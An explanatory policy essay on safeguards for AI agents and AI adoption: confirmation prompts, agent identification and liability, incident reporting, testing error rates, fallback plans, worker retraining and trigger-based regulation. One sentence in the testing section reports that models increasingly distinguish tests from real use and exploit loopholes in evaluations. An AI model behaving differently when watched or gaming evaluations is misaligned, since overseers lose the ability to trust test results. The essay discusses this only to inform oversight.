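Users may approve every confirmation request without reading it. Asking less often should help. In Anthropic's logs, only about one action in 125 appeared to be irreversible, so an agent that asked only before those actions would rarely interrupt its user. The payment or email software should trigger the request, because the model may fail to flag a permanent action. Another option is to hold each payment or email for ten minutes so that the user can cancel it.

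### Identification, liability and incident reports

An agent can identify itself to a shop by signing its requests, and standards for this exist. The signature shows which software sent the request, but settling a dispute also requires knowing whose agent it was. A payment company could keep that information and release it only to a bank or court. In Europe, providers must make sure that people know when they are dealing directly with an AI system, such as an agent that telephones a restaurant.

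Criminals won't sign their agents' requests honestly. Unsigned traffic will be a useful warning sign only once most legitimate agents sign their requests. Missing provenance data has the same limitation. Shops could also use identification to shut out competitors' agents. Regulators could let shops refuse an agent for its record of fraud or errors, but not solely because of who made it.

The law on mistaken purchases by agents is unsettled. Agent companies have less reason to prevent errors if users always pay for them. Making the companies always pay would give users less reason to write clear instructions, and some companies may withdraw their products. A reasonable rule would assign the loss to whoever could have prevented it most easily. For example, the agent company would pay if the log shows that the user asked for size 9 and the agent ordered size 8, and the user would pay if the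 request gave no size. Legislation could take years, but companies can write a rule like this into their contracts within weeks.

Courts and regulators would also need better records of what goes wrong. The EU's AI Office gained full enforcement powers over providers of general-purpose models in August 2026, and Kovalchuk notes that it can demand their risk-management records. Those records concern the models, so they may contain little about an agent that pays the wrong supplier. A useful incident report would include the type of action, the loss, whether a person had approved it, and how many similar actions went right. Companies may fear that honest reporting will make them look worse than their competitors. Aviation regulators address a similar fear by keeping many reports confidential, and regulators of AI agents could do the same while publishing industry-wide incident rates.

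### Tests, fallbacks and help for workers

Testing an AI system on real cases alongside staff takes longer the rarer its errors must be. For 95% confidence, a rough rule is

cases needed without an error = 3 ÷ highest acceptable error rate

To show that a system misses fewer than one urgent scan in 10,000, a hospital would need to test it on 30,000 urgent scans with no misses. A hospital with 20 urgent scans a day would need more than four years to do this. Thirty hospitals of that size could finish in 50 days if they shared their results. Health services could save years by agreeing on a common test before anyone buys the system.

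Tests can still miss problems. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Testing on real cases makes the difference harder to detect, but not impossible. Suppliers also change their models, so staff would need to keep checking a sample after the launch and repeat the test after a major update. EU law requires organisations that use AI to give their staff adequate training in it, but does not require a test of this kind.

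When a shared supplier fails, an organisation needs another supplier, a manual procedure or permission to stop work. A second supplier gives less protection if it rents computers from the same cloud company as the first. Processing 500 invoices a day by hand, at five minutes each, would take about 42 hours a day, which is work for five to six clerks. If a fifth of the invoices are urgent, one clerk could nearly keep up with those, so deciding in advance what can wait greatly reduces the staff needed. Managers may object to paying for skills and contracts they rarely use. Working by hand one day a month would take about 5% of the labour of doing so every day, keep staff in practice and show whether the plan works.

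Help for displaced workers is among the slowest measures to set up, because training centres must find instructors and design courses before anyone can enrol. Suppose AI displaces 15,000 workers a year in a region that can retrain only 10,000. After three years, 15,000 people are waiting. If the region then doubles its places to 20,000 a year, clearing the queue takes another three years.

The usual argument against expanding early is that courses may teach the wrong skills, because nobody knows which jobs will disappear. This is a good reason to delay specialised courses, but a much weaker reason to delay income support, job-search help or the recruitment of instructors who can teach several subjects.

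### Acting early or waiting

The case for acting early is strongest where measures take a long time to put in place and harm is hard to undo, but early measures can be ineffective and still become permanent. All eight platforms in the Post's test deleted C2PA metadata, so a government that had relied on it alone for labelling in 2025 would have lost its labels on all of them.

A simple calculation shows what the choice depends on. Suppose a measure costs $10 million. If a suspected problem turns out to be real, the measure prevents $50 million of harm if it starts now, but only $20 million if it starts a year later, when better evidence has arrived. With a probability p that the problem is real, the expected net benefits in millions of dollars are

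act now: 50p − 10

wait: p × (20 − 10) = 10p

Acting now is better than waiting if p, the probability that the problem is real, is above 25%. A government that puts p at 30% would therefore do better to act, even though it thinks the problem is probably not real. This calculation assumes that the evidence will settle the question within a year and that the measure works, and either assumption could easily be false.

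Measures that protect against several dangers are safer choices under this kind of uncertainty. A call-back also stops a human impersonator, and a fallback plan also helps in an ordinary power cut. This supports Kapoor and colleagues' emphasis on resilience and applies whether AI progresses quickly or slowly.

### Planning by trigger

A trigger is a compromise between acting early and waiting. Planners choose an indicator, a threshold and an action in advance, so nobody has to argue about the response after the number arrives. The threshold has to allow for the lead time. If the indicator follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, then

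threshold odds = target odds × e^(−k × lead time in years)

where the odds are users divided by non-users and k is the speed of growth.

Suppose American regulators want essential companies to have tested fallback plans by the time half of US firms use AI, and the rules would take 18 months to work. The indicator is the Census Bureau's national rate, which was 25.0% in the survey ending 1 November 2026. The target odds are 1, because half of firms would be users. The right threshold depends on which period's growth continues:

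| | Growth since November 2025 | Growth since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed (k) | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Half of firms use AI | December 2028 | June 2028 |
| Threshold for starting | 32% | 27% |
| Date the rate reaches it | June 2027 | December 2026 |

The plans would be about four months late if regulators chose 32% and growth followed the faster curve, and about six months early if they chose 27% and growth followed the slower curve. The lower threshold seems better, since having a fallback plan early is a much smaller problem than not having one when it is needed.

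A single survey is too noisy to start the process. An average of six successive surveys would include each of the Bureau's panels once, but it would lag behind the latest rate by about five weeks. The rate would rise by roughly one percentage point in that time, so the threshold for the average should be 26%. Regulators would also have to specify the wording of the question, because another change in wording could set off the trigger by itself.

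The Census rate doesn't measure dependence on AI, so the first step should take little effort, such as drafting the rules and asking essential companies how long they could work if their AI supplier failed. Regulators could use the answers to set a second trigger for making the plans compulsory. On either growth curve, the national rate would pass 27% by about January 2027, so regulators would have to begin the first step almost immediately, while only about one firm in four uses AI.
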